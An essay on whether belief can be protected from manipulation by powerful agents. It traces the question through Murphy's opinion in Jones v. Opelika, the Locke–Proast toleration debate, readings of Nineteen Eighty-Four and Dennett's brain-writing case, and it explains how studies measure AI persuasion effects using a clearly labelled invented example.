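# Can Belief Be Protected from Manipulation by Powerful Agents? The Arguments, the Evidence and AI Persuasion

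## What it means to call belief inviolable

To call belief inviolable is to say that no outside power can, or may, determine what a person believes. Dissenting in *Jones v. Opelika* (1942), U.S. Supreme Court Justice Frank Murphy wrote that "the most tyrannical government is powerless to control the inward workings of the mind". The idea was already old, and philosophers had mostly applied it to religion. It is disputed again because AI systems can now argue individually with very many people, and researchers can measure how those conversations affect people's opinions. Inyoung Cheong's *AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy* (2024) opens with Murphy's sentence and argues that AI systems put it in doubt.

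The case was about licences to sell books and had little to do with mind control. Opelika, a town in Alabama, required a licence from anyone who sold books, and it prosecuted a Jehovah's Witness named Jones who had offered pamphlets on the street at two for five cents. The majority upheld his conviction, along with similar ones from Arkansas and Arizona. Murphy saw the licence fees as a tax on spreading religious ideas. He divided freedom of speech, press and religion into a freedom to think and a freedom to act. He said the freedom to act is qualified because actions can collide with other people's rights. He called the freedom to think "absolute of its own nature" and gave the remark about tyrannical governments as the explanation.

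The majority agreed with Murphy that government cannot reach the mind. Justice Reed, who wrote its opinion, held that neither courts nor constitutions can compel people to believe against their faith. He concluded that because the mind stays free whatever happens, government may regulate what people do with their pamphlets. Murphy thought a free mind was of little use to missionaries who could not spread their message. After a rehearing, the U.S. Supreme Court vacated the earlier judgments and reversed the convictions in *Jones v. Opelika* (1943). That settled the dispute over the fees, but neither side had questioned whether the mind really is out of reach.

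Murphy's sentence conflates two claims. "Powerless" describes what governments can do, which evidence could disprove, while "absolute" is a legal term for a right that yields to no competing interest, which no experiment could refute. The word "inviolable" has the same ambiguity. In his sceptical essay *Freedom of Thought?* (2021), the law professor Frederick Schauer notes that the label could mean either that thoughts are physically unreachable or that people have a duty to leave them alone.

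### Fact, right and resilience

Factual inviolability is the claim that an outside agent cannot produce or remove a person's beliefs against that person's own judgement. Normative inviolability is the claim that no one may do so, whether or not anyone can. Resilience of belief is the degree to which people's beliefs withstand attempts to change them. Three invented cases show how widely these can diverge.

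Suppose a government has a drug that can make anyone believe anything, and gives it to a sleeping dissident, who wakes without her convictions. Factual inviolability is false in that world, and her beliefs showed no resilience. Nearly everyone would still say the government wronged her, which is the normative claim. In *Why Is It Wrong To Punish Thought?*, the legal philosopher Gabriel Mendlow calls the right at stake a right of mental integrity, which is a right to be free from direct and forcible manipulation of one's mind.

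Suppose a man wrongly believes that his neighbour has poisoned the well, and sets out to kill the neighbour. If no drug, threat or trick can remove this belief against his judgement, factual inviolability holds. Many people would say that anyone who did have such a means would be entitled to use it, and if they are right, normative inviolability fails for this belief. (Mendlow's argument counts against this view, at least where the state removes the belief.) The belief is not resilient either, since a laboratory report on the water makes the man drop it at once, by his own judgement.

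A hypnotist could show resilience alone by trying to plant a silly falsehood in fifty volunteers, all of whom agreed to the attempt beforehand, and succeeding with only one. That success refutes factual inviolability, and the volunteers' consent removes the moral objection. Belief still proved resilient, because the other forty-nine kept theirs intact.

The hypnotist's case also shows that the same evidence can bear differently on inviolability and resilience. One well-documented exception refutes factual inviolability, which is a universal claim, but is almost no evidence about resilience, which is a rate. Similarly, a long run of failed attempts at conversion is good evidence that beliefs are resilient, but only weak evidence that nobody could ever override them.

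### What people believe and what they say

A belief is what a person takes to be true. An attitude is how far the person favours something. A profession is what the person says they believe, and behaviour is what the person does. An engineer who becomes convinced that a railway will cost twice the estimate has changed a belief, but may support the railway as warmly as before. A prisoner who signs a confession under threat has changed what he professes and how he behaves, but his belief about what he did may be unchanged, and nobody can tell from the signature whether it is.

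Rulers have often settled for controlling what people profess. Spinoza remarked in 1670, in a line that Schauer cites, that every king would sit safely on his throne if minds were as easy to control as tongues. In *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three against requiring pupils to salute the flag. A child can salute and still think what they like. Someone who agreed entirely with Murphy that governments cannot reach the mind could therefore still object to the salute, because it forced pupils to profess a belief whether or not they held it.

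In practice, it is hard to tell whether a regime, a sect or a machine has changed what people believe, mainly because their words and actions may not match their beliefs. Crowds may chant out of fear, and a sect member who has quietly lost his faith may go on reciting the creed for years.

### Persuasion, manipulation, coercion and power

Persuasion is changing someone's mind by offering reasons they can inspect and reject. Manipulation is influencing someone by deceiving, bypassing or exploiting their judgement. Coercion is using force or threats to make someone act against their will.

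These are working definitions, and the one for manipulation is the most disputed. Helen Norton, whose account Cheong summarises, distinguishes manipulation from deception. A deceiver misrepresents facts, while a manipulator covertly exploits weaknesses in someone's thinking or emotions and may never say anything false. In Norton's account, manipulators also act for their own advantage. Cheong drops the requirement of intent for AI systems, because design choices and training data can steer users without anyone intending it. The definition of coercion is also unsettled. Ahmed Shaheed, who wrote *Freedom of thought* (2021) as the United Nations' independent expert on freedom of religion or belief, finds no single definition in human rights law. He notes that a UN committee has counted restrictions on schooling, medical care and employment as coercive, alongside threats of violence. He separately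 describes "modification", which means changing thoughts by acting directly on the chemistry or function of the brain.

Coercion is poorly suited to changing beliefs in particular, because a threat gives its target a reason to say something but no reason to think it true. The philosopher John Locke based his case against religious force on this difference. Manipulation doesn't have this limitation, since it works on the judgement people use to form beliefs.

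For the purpose of influencing belief, an agent is powerful when it has far more information, resources or control over a person's surroundings than that person has. The agent can be a state, a firm, a group or an AI system. Power is relative, so a company that is powerful compared with a single customer may be weak compared with a regulator. The kind of advantage also varies. A prison guard may know less than a prisoner but still decide whom the prisoner talks to and when he sleeps. A chatbot does not have this control over a user's surroundings, but it can produce supporting facts faster than the user can check them.

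A powerful agent can persuade without manipulating. A doctor knows much more than her patient, for example, but may influence the patient only by giving reasons. The imbalance still weakens the patient's ability to inspect and reject those reasons, and persuasion depends on that ability. Shaheed therefore treats asymmetrical power as one factor among several, along with consent, concealment and harm. To assess it, he asks whether the influencer uses its position to promote one narrative and shut out others, whether it does so openly and consistently, and whether the person being influenced can change the arrangement or appeal against it.

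### Two inferences from fact to right

Two arguments try to settle whether people have a right against outside control of their minds by asking whether such control is possible. The first is that nobody can control a mind from outside, so minds need no protection. The second is that people can, so the supposed right is empty.

The first has influenced the law. Patrick O'Callaghan, Cronin and colleagues (2023), in *The right to freedom of thought*, ask why a right that the United Nations recognised in 1948 is so rarely litigated. Part of their answer is that lawyers saw the right as symbolic, because they found violations hard to imagine and because no one can observe thinking. They also suggest that rights to expression and privacy already provided much of the same protection. Kate Jones (2020), in *Mental Autonomy Must be Preserved as Tech Advances*, a comment for the policy institute Chatham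 House, likewise observes that freedom of thought and freedom of opinion had seldom seemed under systemic threat before.

The argument's conclusion would not follow even if its premise were true. Torture that fails to change a belief still injures the person who holds it, and a state that cannot alter opinions can still punish people for having them. The premise is also narrower than it sounds. It rules out overriding someone's judgement, but not indirect control of belief, which means changing what someone believes by changing the evidence, company, attention or habits from which their beliefs arise. For example, a government that owns every newspaper can have considerable influence over what readers conclude without impairing their judgement.

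The crude form of the second argument is mistaken, since burglary does not show that nobody has a right to their property. A better version starts from the fact that people influence one another's thoughts all the time, while international law protects thought without exception. An absolute right against something so ordinary seems bound either to forbid ordinary conversation or to be read so narrowly that it forbids nothing. O'Callaghan and colleagues recognize the first danger: if a listener's absolute right to be free of impermissible influence conflicts with a speaker's qualified right to speak, the listener always wins, and people may grow afraid to speak. Schauer objects on different grounds, doubting that highly effective persuasion differs profoundly from attaching a penalty to someone's thoughts. To answer this version of the argument, a defender of the right has to say which kinds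 of influence it forbids and why.

### How researchers measure influence

Experiments can measure only one of the three ideas, resilience. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical design. Adults in the United Kingdom rated their agreement with written political statements on a scale from 0 to 100, talked with an AI system instructed to persuade them, then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers calculated the effect, in percentage points, as the difference between the two groups' average final ratings.

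The control group accounts for changes in ratings that would happen anyway, as when people reread the question, remember something from the news, or answer a little differently the second time. The initial ratings show whether the groups started at similar levels and make the estimate more precise.

In a hypothetical experiment, two thousand people rate the statement "The city should close its centre to cars". Researchers randomly assign half of them to a conversation with a persuasive chatbot and half to a control group.

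| Average agreement, 0 to 100 (invented) | Before | Straight after | One month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive conversation | 50 | 59 | 55 |
| Control group | 50 | 51 | 52 |
| Difference between the groups | 0 | 8 | 3 |

The people who talked to the chatbot moved by 9 percentage points and the control group moved by 1, so the effect is 8 points. A month later the groups are 3 points apart, so about 38% of the effect has persisted. This is close to what Hackenburg and colleagues found in a real study, where 36% to 42% of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained after a month.

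Many studies use other scales, such as seven boxes from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", so their effects can't be compared in points. Researchers therefore divide the effect by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers normally vary. If the standard deviation in the invented survey is 25 points, the effect is 8 ÷ 25, or 0.32 standard deviations. On a more divisive question, with a standard deviation of 40 points, the same 8-point effect would be 0.2 standard deviations.

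Percentages also need careful reading. Hackenburg and colleagues report that a model told to rely on facts and evidence was 27% more persuasive than one told simply to be as persuasive as possible. That 27% is a difference of a little over 2 points on the scale, from 8.34 to 10.60.

An average also doesn't show who moved. An average shift of eight points could mean that every participant shifted by eight, or that one in ten swung from 10 to 90 while the rest stayed where they were. Those are very different findings for a theory of whether minds can be overridden.

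Agreement with a political opinion is an attitude, and researchers learn of it only through what participants profess on the scale. Some may report a shift to oblige the researchers. An effect that lasts a month makes that less likely, though a person may also repeat an answer to look consistent. The size of the effect also doesn't show how the change came about, because a participant who weighed good reasons and one who believed a fabricated statistic can add the same 8 points to the total. A percentage-point effect therefore bears directly on resilience, but it bears on factual inviolability only with further evidence about what happened in the conversation.

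## The argument that force cannot produce belief

The best-known argument that rulers cannot reach the mind comes from John Locke's *A Letter concerning Toleration* (1689). Locke wrote it in Latin in 1685, while in exile in the Dutch Republic, just after Louis XIV had withdrawn legal protection from French Protestants and begun converting them by force. Most Christian governments of the time thought it their duty to promote the true religion and punish people who refused it. Locke replied that the "magistrate", his word for any civil ruler, has no business saving souls. One of his reasons was that a ruler's tools don't work on beliefs. With the implicit steps filled in, the reasoning goes:

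1. The magistrate's only special instrument is outward force, meaning laws backed by penalties.
2. Force acts on the will. It changes what people choose to do by making some choices costly.
3. Belief does not obey the will.
4. So force cannot produce belief.

Locke allows that a magistrate may argue with his subjects, but so may anyone else, and his office adds only the power to punish. To support the third premise, he says that only "light and evidence" can change people's opinions, and that bodily suffering supplies neither. To get from the conclusion to toleration, he also needs the religious premise that God accepts worship only from people who believe in it. If so, forced worship saves nobody and adds hypocrisy to the worshipper's other sins.

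The Letter contains two other main arguments that are easily confused with this one. Richard Vernon (2010), in his introduction to *Locke on Toleration*, calls them the arguments from mandate and from error. The argument from mandate is that nobody has authorised magistrates to look after souls. God gave them no such commission, and people cannot hand over responsibility for their own salvation. The argument from error is that there is only one true religion and rulers disagree about which it is, so if everyone had to follow their ruler's religion, most people would be damned. Locke introduces the argument from error by supposing that penalties *can* change minds, so it doesn't depend on the conclusion above. The argument from mandate is less independent, since part of Locke's reason for saying that people can't hand over this responsibility is the third premise, that nobody can make his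 faith follow another person's orders.

### Whether belief obeys the will

In 1988 the American philosopher William Alston asked readers to imagine being offered $500 million to believe that the United States is still a British colony. They could say they believed it and act as if they did, but they could not start believing it just by deciding to. Alston thought this was a fact about human psychology, and that people lack this ability just as they lack the ability to stop their own digestion.

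The British philosopher Bernard Williams had made a stronger claim in "Deciding to Believe" (1973), that believing at will is close to incoherent. To believe something is to take it to be true. If a woman could acquire beliefs at will, she could acquire them whether or not they were true, and she would know that she could. Suppose she wills herself to believe that her brother is alive. If she remembers doing so, she knows that she adopted the thought regardless of whether he is, and it is hard to see how she could still regard it as a belief rather than a comforting fantasy.

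Williams's argument faces two well-known difficulties. Jonathan Bennett imagined a community of people who can will themselves into beliefs but immediately forget having done so. This seems coherent, so Williams's argument may rule out only believing at will while remembering it. Carl Ginet thought that ordinary people sometimes do decide to believe. In his example, a man fifty miles from home is asked whether he locked the front door, thinks that he did, and decides to believe it. Even if this is believing at will, the man already leaned that way and had little evidence against it. The people Locke had in mind were sure that the official church was wrong, and Ginet's example gives no reason to think they could have decided to believe otherwise.

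Direct control of belief, where someone believes a thing simply by choosing to, is rare or impossible, but indirect control is common. As Vernon points out, Locke himself described indirect control in his *Essay concerning Human Understanding*. A person who sees something as yellow can't choose to see it as black, but he can choose where to look. Choices about what to read, whom to listen to and how long to think about a question indirectly affect what a person believes.

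Blaise Pascal, the French mathematician, gave the classic example in his *Pensées* (1670). After arguing that it is prudent to bet on God's existence, he imagines a man who accepts this but can't believe. Pascal advises him to copy people who were once in his position by taking holy water, having masses said, and behaving in every way as if he believed. In time, Pascal says, belief will come. The man decides only to live among believers and do as they do, and he lets habit and company change what he believes.

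Pascal's man chooses this regimen, but the way it works doesn't require him to choose it. If living as a believer tends to produce belief, it might also do so for someone whom the law compels to live that way.

### Proast's reply

In *The Argument of the Letter Concerning Toleration, Briefly Consider'd and Answer'd* (1690), the Oxford chaplain Jonas Proast agreed with Locke that nobody can compel the understanding and that only reasons can properly convince it. But he denied that force is therefore useless. He argued that a ruler can use force to make people consider arguments they would otherwise ignore, and that force then serves the truth "indirectly and at a distance". The penalty acts on the will, the will directs the person's attention to reasons, and the reasons produce the belief. Each step is consistent with Locke's second and third premises.

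Proast also argued that people needed force to make them examine their religion. He thought most people get their religion from their upbringing, from people they admire or from worldly advantage, and then grow fond of it because it is theirs, much as parents dote on unremarkable children. When someone challenges them, they look up how their own side defends itself, become more confident, and then get angry with anyone who suggests examining both sides. Proast thought gentle admonition couldn't reach people in this state. He wanted force to work like "Thorns and Briars" laid in the wrong road, which would at least make travellers stop and ask whether they had lost their way.

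Proast thought the penalties had to be moderate. He rejected burning, maiming, starvation in prison and confiscation of estates, partly because he expected victims to detest the religion they were punished for rejecting, and onlookers to assume that people who suffered so much must have a good cause. He never specified the right penalties, but his rule was to use as much force as ordinarily gets people "of common discretion", who are not desperately obstinate, to weigh the matter carefully. Vernon assumes that he meant fining people who refused to attend the established church and barring dissenters from universities and public office.

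Proast argued that if force is useful and even necessary for saving souls, then someone must have the right to use it. Otherwise, God would have left mankind without the means to an end that he cares about. Proast thought the obvious holder of this right was the civil sovereign, who already had the power to compel.

### Locke's answers

Locke replied in three further letters, the last of them unfinished when he died. In the Second Letter, he concedes Proast's point that force may do some service indirectly, writing "I grant it". He says he had denied only that force has any "proper efficacy" to enlighten the understanding, not that God might turn anything to good use, as Jesus used clay and spittle to cure blindness. He also calls Proast's proposal new, which Vernon finds disingenuous because Christians had been citing Augustine's use of the gospel phrase "compel them to come in" for more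 than a thousand years. Vernon concludes that Locke implicitly gave up the argument in its original form and moved the dispute from what states can do to what they have authority to do.

Locke's main answer on authority is that an act's usefulness doesn't give anyone the right to do it. Running a man through with a sword has sometimes saved his life by opening a hidden abscess, but nobody thinks this makes it lawful surgery. Castration might help some men to be chaste, but no magistrate may castrate his subjects for the good of their souls. This seems right as far as it goes, but Proast had also claimed that force was necessary. Locke answers that preaching spread Christianity in its first centuries without help from magistrates, so penalties can't be necessary.

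Locke also argued that Proast's penalties would do their indirect job badly. Proast wanted to punish people for not considering, but the law would punish them for dissenting. Locke compared this to a law that punishes stammering but is supposedly meant to stop swearing. The penalties would fall on some dissenters who had thought hard about religion and spare many conformists who had never thought about it. Locke expected to find more unthinking people in the national church than outside it, because careless people tend to go where the jobs are. Vernon reports that under this pressure Proast retreated to saying that Anglicans need not consider, because they already have the right view. This retreat is very damaging to his scheme, since the penalties were supposed to get people to think.

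The magistrate also can't tell when to stop the punishment. He can see whether someone attends church, but not whether they have weighed the arguments. If a dissenter says that he has considered the matter and hasn't changed his mind, the magistrate can either take his word for it, in which case he will punish hardly anyone, or keep punishing him until he agrees. Locke asks what difference there is between punishing a man to bring him to mass and punishing him until he considers reasons "sufficient to convince" him that he ought to go.

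Locke's most damaging reply to Proast's account of how force helps is that force itself biases people's judgment. Proast had said that penalties would "balance" people's prejudices. Locke answers that putting punishment in one scale and impunity with hopes of promotion in the other no more makes a man weigh impartially than a prince makes a judge upright by bribing and threatening him. A penalty on one conclusion gives people a motive to reach the other, whatever the evidence. Proast might reply that the two biases cancel out, but this would require the magistrate to know how prejudiced each person was and set each fine accordingly, whereas a flat fine is the same for all dissenters.

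Finally, Locke returned to the problem that rulers can be wrong about religion. Proast had specified that force should serve the true religion, not simply the ruler's own. In his *Third Letter for Toleration* (1692), Locke answered that magistrates can't know with certainty which religion is true, so each has to act on his own persuasion. A king of France who follows the rule "use force for the true religion" will therefore use it for Catholicism. In the *Fourth Letter*, Locke responded to an attempt to limit the rule to rulers whose belief rests on sufficient grounds. He said this limit excludes no one, because every ruler judges for himself whether his grounds are sufficient.

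Proast had anticipated some of this, arguing that moderate penalties were too weak to tempt anyone who cared about salvation into professing a falsehood. He thought that if the magistrate was wrong, his subjects would have suffered a tolerable inconvenience and would know better than before where the truth lay. This assumes that examining the question tends to lead people to the truth. Locke doubted that, because most people can't detect the fallacies of trained controversialists, and even trained people go wrong. He told the story of the learned Reynolds brothers, one Protestant and one Catholic, who argued until each had converted the other. They still disagreed, so at least one of them had carefully reasoned his way into error. Vernon calls the story apocryphal.

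### Books and teachers

Jeremy Waldron is the most influential modern critic of Locke's argument. In *Locke, Toleration and the Rationality of Persecution* (1988), he asks whether Locke's case could dissuade anyone from persecution now, and finds it "inadequate and unconvincing". Like Proast, he takes the argument from belief to be Locke's main one. He then uses Locke's own *Essay* against it. If belief depends on perception, and perception depends on what a person attends to, then anyone who controls what there is to attend to can influence what that person believes. A state can require people to read some books, stop them from getting others, and choose who teaches them.

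Vernon regards this objection as extremely damaging to Locke, and lists modern ways to control evidence, such as censorship, broadcasting licences, state-owned media, destroyed records and retouched photographs. He adds that a state with limited influence over adults who already hold their beliefs probably has much more over the next generation. There is evidence that schools and censors have some success in shaping beliefs. *Orthodoxy, Orthopraxy, and Locke's Arguments for Toleration* (Ferg and Hall, 2022) credits the point about controlling evidence to Proast, but his pamphlet proposes penalties for dissenters, not control over what they read.

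The difference matters because Proast's method works through the victim's will, while Waldron's doesn't have to. A man fined for dissent knows the state is pressuring him and can pay the fine and keep dissenting, but a girl who grows up without ever hearing of an alternative has nothing to resist. Several of Locke's answers to Proast therefore don't work against Waldron's method. Censors don't need to check whether anyone has considered the arguments, and they may provoke little resentment if readers don't know what is missing. The arguments from error and authority still apply, since a censor is as fallible as a magistrate who levies fines and has no more been given authority over people's beliefs.

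Another gap in the argument from belief is that it can only restrain a ruler who wants real conversions. A ruler content with outward conformity can accept all four steps and go on persecuting. Locke suspected that most persecutors were like this. He observed that when a dissenter gives in and joins the church, nobody checks whether he is convinced, and that people were taking the sacrament to keep their posts or to get a licence to sell ale.

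### Sincerity, duty and the centre of Locke's case

Some of Locke's defenders think Proast and Waldron criticized the wrong argument. Paul Bou-Habib, whose 2003 article Timothy Stanton discusses in *Locke and the Politics and Theology of Toleration* (2006), takes Locke's main claim to be that persecution cannot give people the right intentions. On this view, getting subjects to hold true beliefs isn't enough, because God also wants sincerity. Ferg and Hall report a similar suggestion from Eric Mack, that even if a state can produce belief in general, it may be unable to produce the kind that brings salvation, because the believer might be moved by the incentive rather than the doctrine.

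This argument works against crude cases, such as the man who takes the sacrament to qualify for his ale licence, but less well against Proast. If a fine gets a woman into church and a sermon there convinces her, the sermon is her reason for believing, and she may go on believing long after Parliament repeals the fine. She seems sincere, unless sincerity requires that a belief have the right history as well as the right grounds. Vernon shows that Locke didn't require this. Locke accepted that people come to their religion in different ways, including by relying on the judgement of someone they admire, and he asked whether a countryman must leave his plough to study Greek and Latin before his faith counts. He objected to people professing what they don't believe, but Proast's convert believes what she professes.

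A defence based on duty is stronger. Each person has a duty to look after his own salvation, and nobody else can perform it for him, so a ruler who takes over the job wrongs his subjects even if he does it well. Proast replied that people left to themselves let their passions or some "crafty Seducer" choose for them, and that penalties would make them take the care they ought to take. Locke answered by asking whether any magistrate had ever punished a man for blindly following his parish priest.

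Proast also asked why people founding a state would give it power over their property and not over their most important interest. After all, people sometimes bind themselves in advance. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast, and addicts sign up for treatment they know they will want to leave. Vernon answers that Ulysses and the addict already know what result they want and can tell afterwards whether they got it. Someone who lets a state form his religion is agreeing to a process that will also change the standards by which he judges it, so even if it goes wrong, he will probably be pleased with the outcome. This is a good reason not to consent to having one's beliefs managed, and it is strongest when the management succeeds in changing them.

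Scholars also dispute whether the argument from belief was ever the centre of Locke's case. Locke himself denied it. When Proast said that the whole strength of the Letter lay in that argument, Locke replied that this was like saying only one beam of a house had any strength, when others would hold up the building without it. Mark Goldie (2010), introducing *A Letter Concerning Toleration and Other Writings*, considers the separation of church and state Locke's overriding argument and the ineffectiveness of force his second. Stanton goes further and says that neither the claim about true belief nor the one about sincerity was fundamental. Locke and his contemporaries took it for granted that force was not *sufficient* to produce either. Many of his contemporaries held that the Fall had left people unable to find God unaided, so a ruler might have to push them towards the good and hope that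 God's grace would do the rest. On Stanton's reading, Locke denied that the push was *necessary*, because he thought people's natural abilities were adequate to discover what God wanted of them.

Stanton's reading explains why Proast could concede in a single paragraph that belief cannot be compelled and still think he had nearly the whole case left to argue. The argument from belief still fails on this reading, but its failure is much less serious for Locke.

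### A shilling a Sunday

England's Act of Uniformity of 1559 fined people one shilling for each Sunday they missed church. A weaver in the 1680s who thought infant baptism had no basis in scripture might go to a Baptist meeting instead.

The first fine has the effect Locke would predict. The weaver can't afford many shillings, so he starts attending the parish church, but his beliefs don't change. He has learned nothing about baptism from being fined. If the churchwardens raised the fine to a pound, he would attend more reliably, but they would still have given him no reason to change his mind.

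Now suppose that the weaver sits through sermons for a year. In the spring the vicar gives an argument for infant baptism that is new to him. He thinks about it for some weeks and decides that it is sound. This is the case Proast describes, and it is possible. The argument convinced him, but he would never have heard it without the fine, so the fine is one of the causes of his belief.

Locke could raise several objections to fining people who miss church, but none would show that the fine had no effect on what the weaver believes. The law fines the weaver's neighbour, who read both sides before becoming a Baptist, but not the man who sleeps through the sermon. A similar law in France would send Protestants to hear sermons in favour of the mass, and some of them would find those convincing too. The weaver also has a reason to agree with the vicar that has nothing to do with baptism, since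 he could then stop feeling like a coward every Sunday.

Finally, suppose the magistrate drops the fine and instead closes the meeting house, bans Baptist books and has the schoolmaster teach the parish catechism. The weaver may die a Baptist, but his daughter, who has never been threatened and has never heard a Baptist argument, believes in infant baptism as a matter of course.

The third premise therefore fails, at least in the sense that Locke's conclusion needs. Belief doesn't obey the will directly, but what people choose to do affects what they later believe, so force that acts on their choices can indirectly change their beliefs, as it did with the weaver. The first premise also fails for any state that runs schools and licenses printers, because such a state has means other than penalties, and those can shape the daughter's beliefs without going through her will. Locke is still right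 that a threat is not evidence, and so nobody can make another person believe something simply by ordering it and punishing refusal. O'Brien, the interrogator in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, wants to do exactly that, and Locke's argument gives us reason to doubt that he could.

Neither case refutes factual inviolability, since neither the weaver nor his daughter came to believe anything against their own judgement. But the magistrate still got both of them to believe what he wanted, and with the daughter he did so partly through her own good judgement.

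## Whether any part of a mind is out of reach

Locke's magistrate could fine the weaver and choose the daughter's schoolbooks, but he couldn't watch them at home or do whatever he liked to their bodies. Someone who thinks the mind is inviolable may say that more power would have made no difference, because each person has some inner part that no power can reach. To test this, we can imagine an agent with total power over one person, as George Orwell did in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949). As a thought experiment, the novel helps to show what "getting inside" someone would involve, but it is fiction, so it is no evidence that anyone could do this to a real prisoner.

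### What O'Brien does to Winston

In George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, Winston Smith and his lover Julia live under a Party that watches its members through screens in their homes and rewrites old newspapers to suit its current policy. They expect to be arrested. Julia says the Party can make people say anything but can't make them believe it, because it "can't get inside you". Winston agrees, and reasons that nobody could alter his feelings, since he couldn't alter them himself. But someone else might alter them by means other than his will, a possibility that Locke's premise that belief doesn't obey the will also leaves open.

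O'Brien, a senior Party member who had posed as a rebel, then spends months torturing Winston. He straps him to a bed, connects him to a machine that causes pain, holds up four fingers, and asks how many there are if the Party says five. Winston eventually says five to make the pain stop. O'Brien turns the pain up again because he can tell that Winston still thinks there are four, and he relents only when Winston really doesn't know. A second machine then stuns Winston and leaves what feels like a gap in his brain. For perhaps half a minute, whatever O'Brien tells him fills the gap and seems certain, and he sees five fingers before the effect wears off.

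Back in his cell, Winston trains himself not to notice arguments against the Party's claims, but he still loves Julia. O'Brien then holds a cage of starving rats up to his face, and Winston begs him to set them on Julia instead. After his release, Winston dismisses a happy childhood memory as false and traces "2+2=5" in the dust on a café table. By the last line, he loves Big Brother, the Party's figurehead.

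Winston says his first "five" without believing it, and O'Brien rejects it for that reason. Later he does believe it, so in the story Julia is wrong to say that the Party can't make people believe things. Philosophers disagree about what Winston has lost.

### Rorty and Conant on what Winston loses

In *Contingency, Irony, and Solidarity* (1989), the American philosopher Richard Rorty used Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* to argue that people have no inner core that is safe from history or other people. He thought a self was a web of beliefs and desires that a person can justify to herself, and that the worst cruelty was to use someone's agony so that "even when the agony is over, she cannot reconstitute herself". On his reading, O'Brien attacks Winston's belief that two and two make four because Winston can't give it up and still make sense of himself. Whether the belief is true doesn't matter,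 and O'Brien would have made Winston believe a truth instead if that would have broken him.

In *Freedom, Cruelty, and Truth* (2000), James Conant disputes these passages at length. He accepts that the novel needs no grand theory of truth. But he can't see why O'Brien, if he only wanted to break Winston, would spend so long arguing about whether certain events happened, or trying to convince Winston that he never saw a photograph that contradicted the Party's history. Rorty's answer was that O'Brien enjoys this kind of torture. Conant thinks O'Brien wants a mind the Party can use, and that the "capacity of individuals to assess the truth of claims on their own" stands in his way. This would explain why the novel keeps returning to simple sums and things in plain sight, because anyone who can count can check whether there are four fingers without asking the Party.

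Conant also uses the Party's claim to have invented the aeroplane. Winston believes the claim is false because he remembers aeroplanes from before the Party existed, but every surviving record supports the Party, and so does everyone he could ask. Rorty held that justifying a belief means justifying it to other people, which would make Winston's belief unjustified. Conant thinks Winston's memory plainly justifies it, since the Party could not have invented something that already existed.

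Conant's argument is stronger than Rorty's. In a reply to Conant, quoted in *Nineteen Eighty-Four, totalitarian lived skepticism, and unlearning how to love* (Löfgren, 2021), Rorty said he had wanted to describe how Orwell's novel looks "through non-Realist eyes", meaning to a reader who no longer thinks of truth as correspondence to reality. This is a fair description of his project, but it doesn't explain why O'Brien cares about the photograph.

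The two readings suggest different protections. If Rorty is right, nothing inside a person will hold out, so protection has to come from institutions that prevent torture and let people talk freely. Rorty summarized this as "if we take care of freedom, truth can take care of itself". He cited a 1944 article in which Orwell called it a fallacy to think that you can be "free inside" under a dictatorship, because people need others to think with.

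On Conant's reading, Winston needs more than freedom to speak. He also needs things to check his beliefs against, such as records the Party can't edit and witnesses it hasn't silenced. Suppose the Party stopped hurting people and let him say whatever he liked about aeroplanes. If every archive had been altered, he would convince nobody, and after enough years he might stop trusting his own memory.

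Conant's reading doesn't save Julia's claim either. The Party can't change the fact that aeroplanes existed before it did, but that fact isn't part of Winston's mind. His memory of it is, and that memory is only as reliable as his brain. Conant has to assume that Winston remembers correctly. Orwell clearly intended this, but a man with an implanted memory of old aeroplanes would feel just as sure.

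Löfgren agrees with Conant that the Party sets out to destroy independent judgement, but she thinks its final aim is to destroy people's capacity to love. This fits the plot, since Winston's treatment ends only when he betrays Julia. She also asks whether "love" in the last line makes sense or only seems to. Similarly, if O'Brien has wrecked Winston's ability to add, Winston may no longer be able to hold any beliefs about sums, including the belief that two and two make five.

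### A brother in Cleveland

In *Brain Writing and Mind Reading* (1975, reprinted in his collection *Brainstorms*), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett examines the idea that brains store beliefs as sentences in a neural code. If a scientist could read this code, she should also be able to write in it. Dennett imagines a scientist rewiring the brain of a man called Tom, as delicately as necessary, to add the false belief "I have an older brother living in Cleveland".

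Later, a friend asks Tom whether he has any siblings, and Tom says that he has an older brother in Cleveland. When the friend asks for the brother's name, Tom may catch himself and say, in astonishment, that he has no brother. Or he may say that he doesn't know the name or anything else about the man, and that he is an only child with an older brother in Cleveland. In the first case, the supposed belief disappears as soon as Tom reflects on it. In the second, the surgery has damaged his rationality, and Dennett thinks we should say that Tom has a compulsion to produce a sentence, not that he believes it.

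The argument relies on how beliefs depend on one another. Believing that you have a brother normally involves believing that he has a name, that he is your parents' son, and that you are not an only child. If the surgeon changes none of Tom's other beliefs, the new one contradicts them, and either Tom notices or he has lost the ability to notice. Elsewhere in *Brainstorms*, Dennett says that a belief is essentially something a person has endorsed because it conforms with the rest of his beliefs. He allows that a person can endorse something "by omission", just by not objecting.

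Winston's half minute of seeing five fingers resembles Tom's first answer, since neither lasts once ordinary thinking returns. The sum he traces in the dust is more like the contradiction about the only child.

Dennett said the case shows that wiring in one belief would require wiring in many others that cohere with it, not that wiring in beliefs is impossible. Even that requirement is too strong for some beliefs. The belief that he has a brother is unusually hard to give Tom, because he has a lifetime of memories of not having one.

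Suppose the surgeon adds the belief that the bar used to be a bank. This conflicts with none of Tom's beliefs, and his beliefs about banks and old buildings support it. If the friend asks how he knows, he can say that somebody must have told him, as people truthfully say about many things they know. Dennett could object that Tom may only have acquired a sentence. Dennett remembers the line "Balzac was married in Berditchev" from a Chekhov play and would repeat it for a thousand dollars, but he doesn't count it among his beliefs. Tom's case is different if he uses the idea, for instance to explain the thick door in the cellar as the entrance to a vault. I see no reason why he couldn't use an implanted idea this way, so long as it fits his other beliefs.

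Now suppose the surgeon also gives Tom's brother a name, a face and a job, adds memories of childhood quarrels, and removes those of being an only child. Dennett suggests that the number of additional beliefs needed might be indefinitely large. But he also points out that he could list more than a thousand things he believes about salt, such as that a grain of it is smaller than an elephant, and that a brain couldn't store every such belief separately, so it must work most of them out when they are needed. If so, the surgeon can insert a fairly small core of beliefs and leave Tom to infer the rest.

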